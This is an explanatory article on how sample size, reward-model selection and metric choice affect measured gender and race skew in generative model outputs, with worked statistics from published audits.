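# How sample size and top-k selection change measured demographic skew in generative model outputs

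## What a demographic skew score measures

A demographic skew score summarises how unevenly a generative model depicts different groups of people. To calculate it, researchers give the model written requests, called prompts, that leave gender, race or age unspecified. They then sort the people in the resulting images or texts into groups by appearance and compare the counts with a standard, such as half women and half men. Most of this work concerns gender in images, as Wu, Nakashima and Garcia note in their survey, *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024).

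The score depends partly on which outputs the auditor counts. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) assembled 378 images from 54 faces generated by the image model SDXL, each in seven versions with lighter or darker skin. Xu then compared picking images at random with taking four candidates at a time and keeping the one rated highest by LAION-Aesthetics, a program that scores how good a picture looks. The images kept this way had darker skin than the random picks by 26.1 degrees on a standard scale of skin lightness, or about one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use. With a different scorer, ImageReward, the difference was only 0.2 degrees, well within random error.

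The case is limited because Xu reports an average skin tone, not the proportion of images showing a group, and because the edited pool differs from what an ordinary SDXL user would see. When Xu repeated the exercise with edited versions of 210 real photographs, the LAION-Aesthetics effect disappeared. The 26-degree shift came from applying that scorer to that pool, so it shouldn't be attributed to either alone.

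### How models produce random outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, uses those probabilities to pick one at random, and adds it to the text. The same prompt can therefore lead to "she" in one run and "he" in the next.

A diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues) explains that such a model is trained to reverse the gradual addition of noise to images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) expresses the finished image as a function of the starting noise and the prompt. If the prompt stays the same and the noise changes, the person in the picture may change too. One image is therefore almost useless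 as evidence of a model's tendencies, and an auditor has to generate many.

### From prompts to a score

An audit has seven steps, and a choice at any of them can move the score.

1. Choose the prompts. Most auditors fill in a template such as "a photo of a [profession]". Wording matters. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) covers 67 occupations in the image generator Midjourney, with one image for each of two prompt styles. Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role.

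2. Generate the outputs under fixed settings. One such setting is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers a diffusion model. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) compares low and high guidance in three image models and finds different shares of women for the same prompts.

3. Keep all the outputs, or only some. A full random sample contains every output drawn independently from the model under the stated settings, with none removed or ranked. Many systems and some auditors do remove or rank. A common method is best-of-N, which *Best-of-$N$ Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) defines as N independent draws followed by the choice of a single best one. The choice usually falls to a reward model, a program that gives each output one score for quality, human preference or match to the prompt.

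4. Label the perceived group. The people in generated images have no gender or ethnicity of their own, so the label can only record how a figure looks. Some auditors ask human annotators, and others use a face classifier or a model that answers questions about pictures.

5. Count the labels. Here the auditor must decide what to do with images that have no usable label. Luccioni and colleagues found a gendered word in 97.7% of their automatic captions but in only 45.6% of the answers from a question-answering model. The average share of women among the gendered results was about 30% either way, but nothing guarantees such agreement when more than half the images drop out.

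6. Compare the counts with a reference distribution, meaning the group shares that would count as no skew.

7. Summarise. An auditor can compute a pooled score on all outputs together, or a per-prompt score for each prompt separately and then take the average. Pooling lets opposite tendencies cancel: a model that draws only male engineers and only female nurses can look balanced overall.

### Shares, gaps and references

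The group share is the proportion of a model's outputs for a prompt that depict a given group. If n outputs have a usable label and n_g of them show group g, the estimated share is n_g / n. The parity gap is the absolute difference between that share and the group's share in the reference distribution:

parity gap = | n_g / n − q_g |

where q_g is the reference share. With two groups the gap is the same for both, since whatever one gains the other loses.

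The table below applies these definitions to two sets of published counts. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports counts for 3,200 images from two commercial systems, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, using prompts that did not mention gender. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) covers photographs from the web rather than generated images, but it gives counts before and after filtering. The filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and discards images with low scores.

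| Images counted | Women | Men | Share of women | Parity gap (equal shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two image generators, neutral prompts | 1,969 | 1,231 | 61.5% | 11.5 points |
| Web photographs before the CLIP filter | 2,444 | 3,070 | 44.3% | 5.7 points |
| The same photographs after the filter | 608 | 847 | 41.8% | 8.2 points |

The top row also illustrates the problem with pooling. The 11.5-point gap describes neither generator because the two lean in opposite directions. Fewer than 15% of the Gemini system's images show men for each of the four prompts.

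All the gaps in the table use equal shares as the reference. Wu and colleagues found that some studies do the same, while others use real-world figures such as those from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The choice may not matter much when results are averaged over many occupations. In the captions that Luccioni and colleagues analysed, women made up 38% of the gendered mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. According to the labour statistics, women made up an average of 47% of workers in the same professions. Changing the reference from 50% to 47% reduces every gap by three points and keeps the three models in the same order.

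For a single occupation, the choice of baseline can reverse which of two models appears more skewed, even though the image counts stay the same. Suppose women hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation, and model A depicts 80 women in 100 images while model B depicts 50. Model A is 30 points above equal shares and matches the workforce, while model B matches equal shares and is 30 points below the workforce.

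Under prompts that named the occupation, Midjourney depicted a woman for 11 of the 67 occupations in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*. Official US workforce figures exist for eight of those 11, and women are the majority of workers in seven of the eight. An auditor who uses equal shares as the baseline will see stereotyping in those images, while one who uses workforce figures will see that the model has the direction right. With only one image per prompt style, neither can tell whether the model exaggerates the workforce imbalance.

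Comparing outputs with equal shares tests whether a model favours one group when the prompt gives it no reason to. Comparing them with workforce statistics tests whether the model departs from present conditions, so a model that reproduces an existing imbalance scores zero. Workforce statistics also vary by country and year, and they do not cover a prompt like "a person laughing". A third option is to use another model as the reference. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to test whether a faster image model keeps the tendencies of the slower one it replaces, and it states explicitly that the slower model is only a baseline and is not presumed to be fair. Counts cannot show which reference is right, so the auditor has to choose one and name it.

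### Two operations called top-k

The phrase "top-k" has two meanings in this field, and they are easy to confuse because both involve keeping the k best of something.

Top-k selection ranks complete outputs by some score and keeps the k highest. For example, a system might generate 100 images and keep the top 10. Best-of-N keeps only the top one. Audits of image search also measure the top-ranked results, but search ranks images that already exist. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an earlier test of CLIP in which about 64% of the images retrieved for gender-neutral queries showed men. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) compares each group's share of the top 100 results with its share of the whole collection, which separates the effect of the ranking from any imbalance already in the collection.

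Top-k sampling limits which tokens a language model can choose as it writes. Before each random draw, the system discards all but the k most probable next tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting k = 2 removes the least likely token and raises the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. This process does not rank or discard finished texts. An auditor could therefore count every output and still miss what the discarded tokens would have produced.

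If a report gives "k = 50" without naming the operation, readers can't tell whether 50 images were kept after selection or each token was chosen from 50 candidates.

### Random error and systematic shift

An auditor wants to know the share a model would show over an unlimited number of outputs under the stated settings, but has only an estimate from a finite number of outputs. That estimate can be wrong by chance or because of how the outputs were selected for counting.

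Random error shrinks as the sample grows. If a model's true share of women is 50%, an estimate from 100 independent images will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and an estimate from 10,000 images by about half a point. The typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many images. Confidence intervals are based on this formula.

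Random error can also look like an effect of prompt wording. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) measures how much the share of men changes across five prompt templates, with 20 images per template. The average standard deviation across templates rises from 9.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But even if the wording stayed the same, batches of 20 images would have a standard deviation of about 11 points for a model with a constant 50% share of men, and about 9 points for one with a constant 80% share. Some, perhaps most, of the apparent sensitivity to wording is probably random error.

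A systematic shift, by contrast, persists as the sample grows. In the web photographs from the table, the CLIP filter kept 24.9% of the images of women and 27.6% of the images of men. These percentages are selection rates, the probability that the filter keeps an image of a given group. The difference between them is a little over twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. If the rates hold, with ten times as many photographs the share of women would still be 44.3% before filtering and near 41.8% after. The larger sample would only make the estimate of the filtered share more precise.

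*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022) found the same thing in large samples of generated faces. It used an older type of image generator and varied truncation, a setting that keeps the random input close to its average. Each truncation level had 10,000 images, so random error was at most about half a percentage point. Stronger truncation still raised the share of faces classified as white when the training photographs were mostly of white people, and the share classified as Black when they were mostly of Black people.

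A shift can also arise when a system adjusts outputs to raise their score instead of choosing among finished ones. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, took 300 faces from the image model PixArt-α and altered the starting noise of each to raise its score from a reward model, leaving the image model's weights unchanged. A classifier's label changed from male to female for 61 faces and from female to male for 3, which raised the share labelled female by about 19 percentage points.

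Abdel Magid and colleagues conclude that a pipeline relying on the reward models they tested "implicitly applies a demographically skewed filter". But selection does not have to increase skew. The images ImageReward selected from Xu's pool had the same average skin tone as the whole pool. Yin and colleagues chose subsets of images to bring a fast model's output closer to that of its slower reference. In their tests, mainly on the colours of objects, this reduced the difference between the two models' outputs, as measured by human annotators, by 10% to 35%.

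To reduce random error without changing the quantity under study, an auditor of a best-of-N system with N set to 4 has to keep N at 4 and repeat the whole procedure more times. Raising N to 100 also generates more images, but each selected image is then the top scorer out of 100 instead of 4. This gives any preference in the scorer more influence over which images are selected, so the demographic shift caused by selection may well grow.

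## Sampling noise in small counts

Sampling noise is the random error in a share measured from a limited number of outputs. An auditor who runs the same prompt twice, generating ten images each time, may get seven men in one batch and four in the other even though the model hasn't changed. Auditors can predict the size of this variation, so they can work out which true shares are consistent with a count before drawing conclusions about the model.

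### One group in one prompt

Suppose a model depicts a man with probability p each time it receives a particular prompt, and each image is an independent draw. The number of men in n images, X, then follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) · p^x · (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x images out of n. The standard deviation of the measured share, X/n, is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is the typical error from the previous section, also called the standard error. For a balanced model and ten images, it is about 16 percentage points, and about 34% of batches of ten will contain seven or more images of the same gender.

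The simplest 95% interval, the Wald interval, is the observed share p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p̂ because the true share p is unknown. It works badly for small counts. If nine of ten images show men, the interval runs from 71% to 109%. If all ten do, the interval has zero width, even though ten images are too few to determine the true share exactly.

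The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every value of p that lies within z standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from p itself and not from p̂. Solving that condition for p gives:

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 7 men in 10 images, the midpoint is 64.4% and the half-width is 24.8 points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. With 140 men in 200 images, it runs from about 63% to 76%. Both samples are 70% men, but only the larger sample's interval excludes the 50% expected from a balanced model.

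Even with 200 images per prompt, sampling error can change how a prompt near a cutoff is classified. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) classifies a prompt as female-dominated when at least 70% of its gendered images show women. The study generated 200 images per prompt for each model and kept prompts with at least 100 usable images. A prompt with 70 women in 100 usable images has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 78%, so some prompts near the cutoff are probably misclassified.

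### When a group never appears

If a group has a true share of p, the chance that it appears in none of n independent images is (1 − p)^n. A group with a true share of 5% is absent from all 20 images in a sample 36% of the time. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing that group at least once needs 59 images.

The same expression gives an upper limit on how common a group could be in the model's outputs when it did not appear in the sample. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 14% for 20 images and 1.5% for 200. The common shortcut 3/n gives 15% and 1.5%. A sample of 20 images with no Black women is therefore compatible with a model that depicts a Black woman in one image out of eight.

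Samples in which every output has the same value also need cautious interpretation. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 20 images for each combination of model, object and prompt, such as "car for women", and recorded attributes such as colour. In 852 cases, or 26.6% of the total, all 20 images had the same value for an attribute. Any one of these cases is consistent with other values appearing in up to 14% of the model's outputs. But if the dominant value had a true share of 86% in every case, only about 5% of cases would be uniform, so most of the 852 must reflect outputs more concentrated than that.

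### Several groups and their intersections

Audits of race, or of race and gender together, divide the same images among more categories. Four racial groups and two genders make eight cells. With 20 images, a perfectly balanced model would average 2.5 images per cell and leave at least one cell empty about 47% of the time. Any skew score calculated from those counts will include some of this noise.

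With 200 images, the estimate is better but still coarse. If 25 of them fall into one cell, the measured share is 12.5% and the 95% Wilson interval is 9% to 18%. That interval covers one cell chosen in advance. If an auditor reports all eight cells, the probability that at least one interval misses its true share can approach 40%. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of intervals. With eight cells, z rises from 1.96 to 2.73 and the interval widens to 7% to 20%.

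Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, developed a method for groups too small for the Wald formula. They audited classifiers, comparing how often a subgroup and everyone else received a favourable decision, but their method extends to any set of categories that don't overlap. For image counts in q categories, it works like this:

1. Count the images in each category: n₁, n₂, …, n_q.
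2. Choose a prior, which describes the plausible shares before any images arrive. The default is a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every possible set of shares as equally likely. Its effect is to add one imaginary image to each category.
3. Combine the prior with the counts. The result is another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters n₁ + 1, n₂ + 1, …, n_q + 1.
4. Draw thousands of sets of shares from that distribution, and compute the quantity of interest for each set. It could be one group's share, a parity gap or a ratio between two groups.
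5. Report the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

The Dirichlet-multinomial model combines a Dirichlet distribution for the category shares with a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two categories. Its interval never has zero width, and the same set of draws works for every comparison among the categories.

One of their subgroups, from a census dataset, contained only two people. The Wald interval for its gap in favourable decisions was only about a point wide, from −20.4 to −19.2 points, because both people had received the same prediction and the formula therefore estimated no variance within the subgroup. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, reproduced the Wald interval, since resampling two identical outcomes can't create variation. The Dirichlet-multinomial interval was much wider, from −19.0 to +48.8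 points. For a subgroup of 1,522 people, the Wald and Dirichlet-multinomial intervals were almost the same.

Ferrara and colleagues switch to the Wald test once each of the four cells in their comparison (two groups, two outcomes) holds at least 30 cases. In one dataset, they flagged 1,159 violations when they lowered that minimum to one case, compared with 1,097 at 30. They also identify groups too small for any result to be significant. When half of all decisions are unfavourable, a group of ten needs at least nine unfavourable decisions before the test detects a disadvantage. Similarly, five images that all show men are not enough to reject a 50% share of men at the usual 5% level, because a balanced model produces five images of the same gender in 6.25% of batches.

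In skew audits, though, the flat prior pulls the estimates towards equal shares. With eight categories, it adds one imaginary image to each. If all 20 real images show white men, the estimated share of white men is (20 + 1)/(20 + 8), or 75%. For an empty cell, the one-sided 95% bound falls from 14% to about 10.5%. When equal shares are also the reference distribution, the prior biases the result towards no skew. The prior has much less effect with 200 images, but in a small audit the auditor should state it and check the result under another one.

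### Images and prompts as samples

Images generated from a single prompt with different starting noise are independent draws, so the binomial model fits. But most headline figures pool many prompts, and readers often take them to describe the model in general. In that case, the prompts are a sample too. Generating twenty more images of a carpenter improves the estimate for carpenters but adds almost no information about nurses.

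The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar images from the same prompt are. For a trait that is either present or absent, it equals the variance across prompts in the true share of images with the trait, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall share. ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same true share, and 1 if each prompt produces only men or only women. It is about 0.5 if half the prompts depict men 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time.

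With m images for each prompt, correlation multiplies the variance of the overall share by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the 1 is the variance that independent images would have, and the second term adds ρ for each of the m − 1 other images that share an image's prompt. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would carry the same information.

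With 50 prompts, 20 images per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 images are equivalent to about 95 independent ones when the auditor generalises to new prompts. Near a 50% share, the standard error is 5.1 points, compared with 1.6 from the simple formula. Generating more images for the same prompts hardly helps. Five images per prompt are equivalent to about 83 independent images and 20 to about 95, and the total cannot exceed 100 however many are generated. One image for each of 1,000 different prompts would be equivalent to 1,000 independent images.

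The design effect doesn't apply if the auditor only wants the average share across those 50 prompts. In the example with shares of 85% and 15%, the standard error of that average is only 1.1 points. The same audit can still give an imprecise estimate for prompts outside the list.

A ρ of 0.5 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotyped defaults in image generators, scores from one seed (the number that fixes an image's starting noise) correlate at 0.62 with scores from another. Those scores aren't group shares, so the figure is only a rough guide. Girrbach and colleagues found that most occupation prompts produced only male-gendered images, which implies a high ρ, while shares for object prompts clustered around 40% women, which implies a much lower one. Because ρ can differ this much between types of prompt, an auditor should estimate it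 from the data being audited.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* also recommends at least three seeds, since a three-seed average has a reliability of 0.83. Reliability here is the proportion of the variation between prompts' averages that reflects real differences between prompts, so it can be high simply because the prompts differ a lot. Three images may be enough to tell a prompt that leans male from one that leans female, but the measured share for each prompt can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

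Resampling whole prompts, or whole groups of related prompts, instead of images can account for the correlation without estimating ρ. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextBias* for 92 occupational roles, each with 18 prompts and 10 images per prompt. They drew roles at random with replacement, kept all of each role's images, recomputed the result and repeated the process. Their score measures how concentrated visual attributes are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving people into settings unrelated to their jobs raised it by 0.045, with a 95% interval of 0.030 to 0.050. The interval reflects a sample of 92 roles, not the 16,560 images from each generator. That matters because some roles had almost no variation in gender. Dancers, for example, were female in 98% to 100% of images, depending on the generator.

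Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, instead treated images as independent. The audit covers 965 images, one from each of 13 models for each of 75 prompts, minus ten refusals. For professions without a strong gender stereotype, 68.3% of 325 images showed men, and a binomial test against 50% gave a p-value below one in ten billion. But those images came from 25 prompts, each given to all 13 models. If ρ across models were 0.5, the design effect would be 7 and the 325 images would be equivalent to about 46 independent ones. The excess of 18 points would then be about two and a half standard errors. The lean towards men probably holds for other professions of this kind, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the p-value implies.

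### How many images audits use

Girrbach and colleagues write that most earlier studies used fewer than 200 prompts and no more than 20 images per prompt. Audits from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in size, and their total image counts are a poor guide to their precision. Choi and colleagues have 8,000 images, but these are spread across 400 combinations of model, object and prompt, an average of 20 images per combination. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 47,040 prompts with eight images each.

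The table shows how precisely each design measures a single prompt in a single model. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval when half the images show the trait. The first row has only one image, so it assumes that image shows the trait.

| Audit | Prompts | Images per prompt and model | 95% interval for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | 75 | 1 | 21% to 100% |
| Luo and colleagues | 47,040 | 8 | 22% to 78% |
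| Kolli and colleagues | 1,656 | 10 | 24% to 76% |
| Choi and colleagues | 80 | 20 | 30% to 70% |
| Girrbach and colleagues | 3,217 | 200 (5 wordings × 40) | 43% to 57% |

A wide interval in the last column is sometimes acceptable. Generating one image per prompt is an efficient way to estimate a model's average over many prompts, because no two images from that model share a prompt. Contreras has between 66 and 75 images for each model in his audit. Gen-4, the model that depicted men least often, did so in 46.7% of its 75 images, which gives an interval of 36% to 58%. This interval excludes a very large lean in either direction, but it doesn't show how often Gen-4 depicts men in any particular profession.

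Twenty images can also be enough when the effect is large. Choi and colleagues compared objects from neutral prompts with objects from prompts that named a demographic group, then shuffled the labels 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. In 269 of 360 comparisons, the observed difference was significant at the 1% level. Detecting a shift from mostly silver laptops to mostly rose gold ones takes far fewer images than measuring a share to within five percentage points.

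Luo and colleagues defend their sample size on different grounds. They call their metrics highly robust because one image per prompt gave results within 0.97% of those from eight. This is plausible for scores averaged over a very large set of prompts, since errors for individual prompts largely cancel. It doesn't apply to a single prompt, where one image can only give a share of 0% or 100%.

### The flattening-curve argument

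Some researchers choose a sample size by plotting the running result and stopping when the curve levels off. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Failure Atlas*. Their system searches for things image models fail to draw, such as a screwdriver or a wooden table. It generates 25 images per prompt and records the success rate, which is how often another model's answers about the images match the prompt. To justify using 25 images, they sampled 100,000 prompts for each of two image models and tracked how the success rate changed as images accumulated. The curve flattened after about 15 images. Beyond 25, the average change was below 0.58 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and below 0.46 for SDXL Turbo. They conclude that 25 images give a sufficiently stable estimate.

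The arithmetic of a running average undermines this conclusion. If the share after n images is p̂, and the next image counts as x = 1 for a success or x = 0 for a failure, the new share is:

p̂ + (x − p̂)/(n + 1)

Adding one image to a sample of n can move the share by at most 1/(n + 1). After 25 images, the 26th can move it by at most about 3.8 points, even if the estimate is far from the true rate. The average move is about 2p(1 − p)/(n + 1), which is 1.9 points when the true rate p is 50% and 0.7 points when it is 90%. The curve has to flatten because each new image has less weight than the one before.

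Averaging over 100,000 prompts flattens the curve further if upward and downward changes cancel. The expected success rate is the same after one image as after 25, so the overall average could be nearly flat from the start while the estimates for individual prompts were still poor.

At 25 images, the standard error near 50% is still 10 points. It is 8 points near 80%, the success rate below which Chen and colleagues label a prompt a failure. If each image counts as one success or failure, a prompt with a true success rate of 85% would fall below that threshold in about 16% of runs. That error rate may be acceptable in a search through hundreds of thousands of prompts, but in a demographic audit, an error of 10 points could easily exceed the difference the auditor hopes to measure.

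A more informative check is to generate a second, independent batch of 25 images and compare the two shares. If the true share is near 50%, the difference between the batches would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The running average hides this variation because each point on its curve uses almost all the same images as the previous point.

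## Why a balanced model can score as skewed

Random error raises a measured group share about as often as it lowers it, so the errors largely cancel when the share is averaged over many prompts. Most skew scores are based on the size of each gap from parity, not its direction, so the errors can't cancel. Suppose a balanced model draws seven men in ten images for one prompt and three in ten for another. The average share of men is 50%, but each prompt is 20 points from parity, so the average gap is also 20 points.

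A metric's chance level is the average score a perfectly balanced model would get at a given sample size. With equal shares as the reference, a balanced model's true parity gap is zero, but its average measured gap with ten images per prompt is 12.3 points. Statisticians call this difference between the average estimate and the true value the estimator's bias, which is unrelated to social bias.

### Jensen's inequality

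Absolute values, maxima, squared distances and divergences are all convex functions of the measured shares. On a graph, a straight line between two points on a convex curve never passes below the curve. The average score of two samples lies on that line, while the score of their average share lies on the curve. Averaging the scores therefore gives at least as high a result as scoring the average. This is Jensen's inequality. For a convex metric f and a measured share p̂ whose average is the true share p:

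E[f(p̂)] ≥ f(E[p̂]) = f(p)

E is the average over all the samples the model could produce. For a balanced model, f(p) is the metric's lowest possible value, and any amount above that is the chance level.

The excess is largest for balanced models and can almost vanish for very skewed ones. If a model draws men 90% of the time, nearly every batch of ten has a male majority. The parity gap in those batches is the share of men minus 50%, so sampling errors in either direction again cancel on average.

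### Majority share with ten images

The majority share is the proportion of a prompt's images that show whichever gender appears more often, averaged over prompts. It should be 50% for a balanced model and 100% for one that always draws the same gender for a given prompt. For an even number of images n, its chance level is:

1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1)

This is roughly 50% plus 40/√n percentage points. The table gives the average score for models with the same true split on every prompt.

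| True split | 10 images per prompt | 20 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 62.3% | 58.8% | 54.0% |
| 60/40 | 64.7% | 62.1% | 60.1% |
| 90/10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

With ten images, a true difference of 10 points between the first two models shrinks to 2.4. Subtracting the chance level of 12.3 points doesn't correct the score. It lowers the 60/40 model's average to 52.4% and the 90/10 model's to 77.7%, because chance inflates the 60/40 model's average by less than 12.3 points and doesn't inflate the 90/10 model's.

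In *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) used this metric with ten images for each of 83 professions to test SFID. This method finds the gender-related parts of a model's internal representation and replaces them with values from ambiguous examples. Without SFID, the image model SDXL scored 83.25% and CoDi scored 84.94%. Both scores are far above 62.3%, so sampling noise can't explain them.

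The true majority share behind SDXL's score is less certain. If every profession had the same split of about 83 to 17, noise would add almost nothing to the score. But a model that always drew one gender for 56% of the professions and split the rest evenly would get the same score with a true average of 78%.

SFID lowered SDXL's score to 81.57% and CoDi's to 82.17% or 82.77%, depending on the variant. Each score is a percentage of 830 images, so SDXL improved by 14 images, or 1.7 points. If the images before and after SFID were independent draws, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 1.8 points, which is more than the improvement. Using the same random seeds for both versions might reduce that error. Even so, these scores are weak evidence that SFID makes images from neutral prompts more balanced.

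Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the metric has no confidence interval, but write that "it accounts for the randomness in text-to-image generation" because it uses ten generations. This does reduce the noise, but because the metric takes the maximum, the remaining noise raises the score. They chose a per-prompt score so that opposite leanings wouldn't cancel, but this increases the score a balanced model would get by chance. Pooling all 830 images would lower that chance score to 51.4%.

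### Distance from equal shares

The L2 distance extends the comparison to any number of groups. With K groups and a measured share p̂_g for group g:

d = √( Σ (p̂_g − 1/K)² )

For a balanced model, each squared term averages (1/K)(1 − 1/K)/n, so d² averages (1 − 1/K)/n. The largest possible distance, when every image shows the same group, is √(1 − 1/K). Dividing d by this maximum gives a score from 0 to 1 whose square averages exactly 1/n. The root-mean-square chance level is therefore 1/√n for any number of groups, or 0.316 with ten images. The average score is lower, because taking a square root gives less weight to large values. With ten images, it is about 0.25 for two groups and 0.30 for seven.

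The lower figures apply to *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, in which Park, An and colleagues (2025) generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts. They calculated the L2 distance for each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by the maximum. They studied system prompts, the fixed instructions that some image generators add before the user's text, and developed FairPro, a method that rewrites the system prompt to avoid stereotypes. With the default system prompt, the generators SANA and Qwen-Image scored 0.906 and 0.925 for gender. FairPro reduced these scores to 0.771 and 0.816.

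All four scores are well above the chance level of 0.25. In the worst case, where each prompt is either perfectly balanced or completely one-sided, noise would account for 0.03 of SANA's default score and 0.075 of its FairPro score. SANA's improvement of 0.135 is too large to be explained by this noise. It may be an underestimate, since noise usually inflates the less skewed version's score more.

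Park and colleagues call their metric Fair Discrepancy. Other papers use almost the same name for different formulas, which matters when comparing scores or looking up a chance level. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) defines "Fairness Discrepancy" as the absolute difference between a group's share and its reference share. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) uses the L2 distance without dividing by the maximum. For seven men in ten images, the absolute difference is 0.20, the plain L2 distance is 0.28 and the normalised L2 distance is 0.40. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* generates 500 images per prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the root-mean-square chance level for two groups is about 0.03. With ten images, it would be 0.22.

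### KL divergence and entropy

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the observed shares are from the reference shares q_g, using logarithms:

KL = Σ p̂_g · ln(p̂_g / q_g)

KL divergence is zero when the measured shares p̂_g match the reference shares q_g. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. When p̂_g is close to q_g, KL is approximately half the sum of (p̂_g − q_g)²/q_g. If the model's true shares equal the reference, each term in that sum averages (1 − q_g)/n. The reference shares add up to 1, so the K terms total (K − 1)/n, and the chance level of KL is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. NDKL, a ranking metric built from KL divergences, also averages above zero when the model's true shares equal the reference.

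Entropy, H = −Σ p̂_g · ln p̂_g, measures how evenly the images spread over the groups and is highest, at ln K, when all shares are equal. Its curve bends the opposite way from KL's, so noise makes it too low, which again looks like skew. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the error is about (K − 1)/(2n), the same size as for KL. When the reference is equal shares, the two errors must match in size because KL is then ln K − H.

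| Metric, two groups | Value without noise | 10 images | 20 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance divided by its maximum | 0 | 0.246 | 0.176 | 0.080 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.667 | 0.688 |

The problem grows with the number of groups. For eight combinations of race and gender and 20 images, the formula gives a chance level of 0.175 nats. A model that was balanced by race but drew men nearly 80% of the time would have about the same KL divergence in an unlimited sample.

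The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/(2n) back to the entropy. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes two versions, one that uses the known number of categories, K, and another that uses the number observed in the sample. An auditor usually knows K, because the labelling scheme fixes it. But if a model never draws six of eight groups, those groups add no noise, and using K = 8 corrects too much. Using the observed number avoids that but corrects too little when a balanced model's sample misses a group by chance.

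Neither version of the correction works when there are few images relative to the number of categories. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the correction to an information measure that can't be negative. It changed the result by an average of 0.114 bits when data were plentiful, which is less than the variation between random seeds. When data were sparse, it subtracted 3.739 bits on average and produced values as low as −3.169.

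### Comparing many groups

Comparisons of how well a classifier works for different groups have the same problem, and the most thorough analysis comes from that field. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarise how much a performance measure, such as accuracy, varies across K groups:

- the difference between the highest and lowest values
- the ratio of the highest to the lowest
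- the largest absolute difference from the average
- the average absolute difference from the average
- the variance
- the generalised entropy index, a measure borrowed from research on economic inequality

They used Jensen's inequality to prove that the measured values of the two absolute differences are too high on average. They also tested all six metrics in a simulation, dividing 5,000 people evenly among K groups, with K from 5 to 150. They spaced the groups' true performance evenly between a lower bound and 90%, drew binomial results and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. Every metric overestimated the true variation.

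The overestimate grew with K, because more groups meant fewer people in each. An auditor comparing 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a model treats languages less equally, even if the true variation were the same. When group sizes are uneven, the number of groups alone doesn't determine which overestimate is larger.

The same calculation applies to image audits if prompts replace groups and the share of men replaces accuracy. The metric then measures how much that share varies across prompts, as in the comparison of prompt templates in *Newer Is Not Fairer*.

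For the variance, Lum and colleagues derive the size of the overestimate. If Y_k is the measured value for group k, μ_k its true value and σ_k its standard error, then:

E[variance of Y] = variance of μ + (1/K) Σ σ_k²

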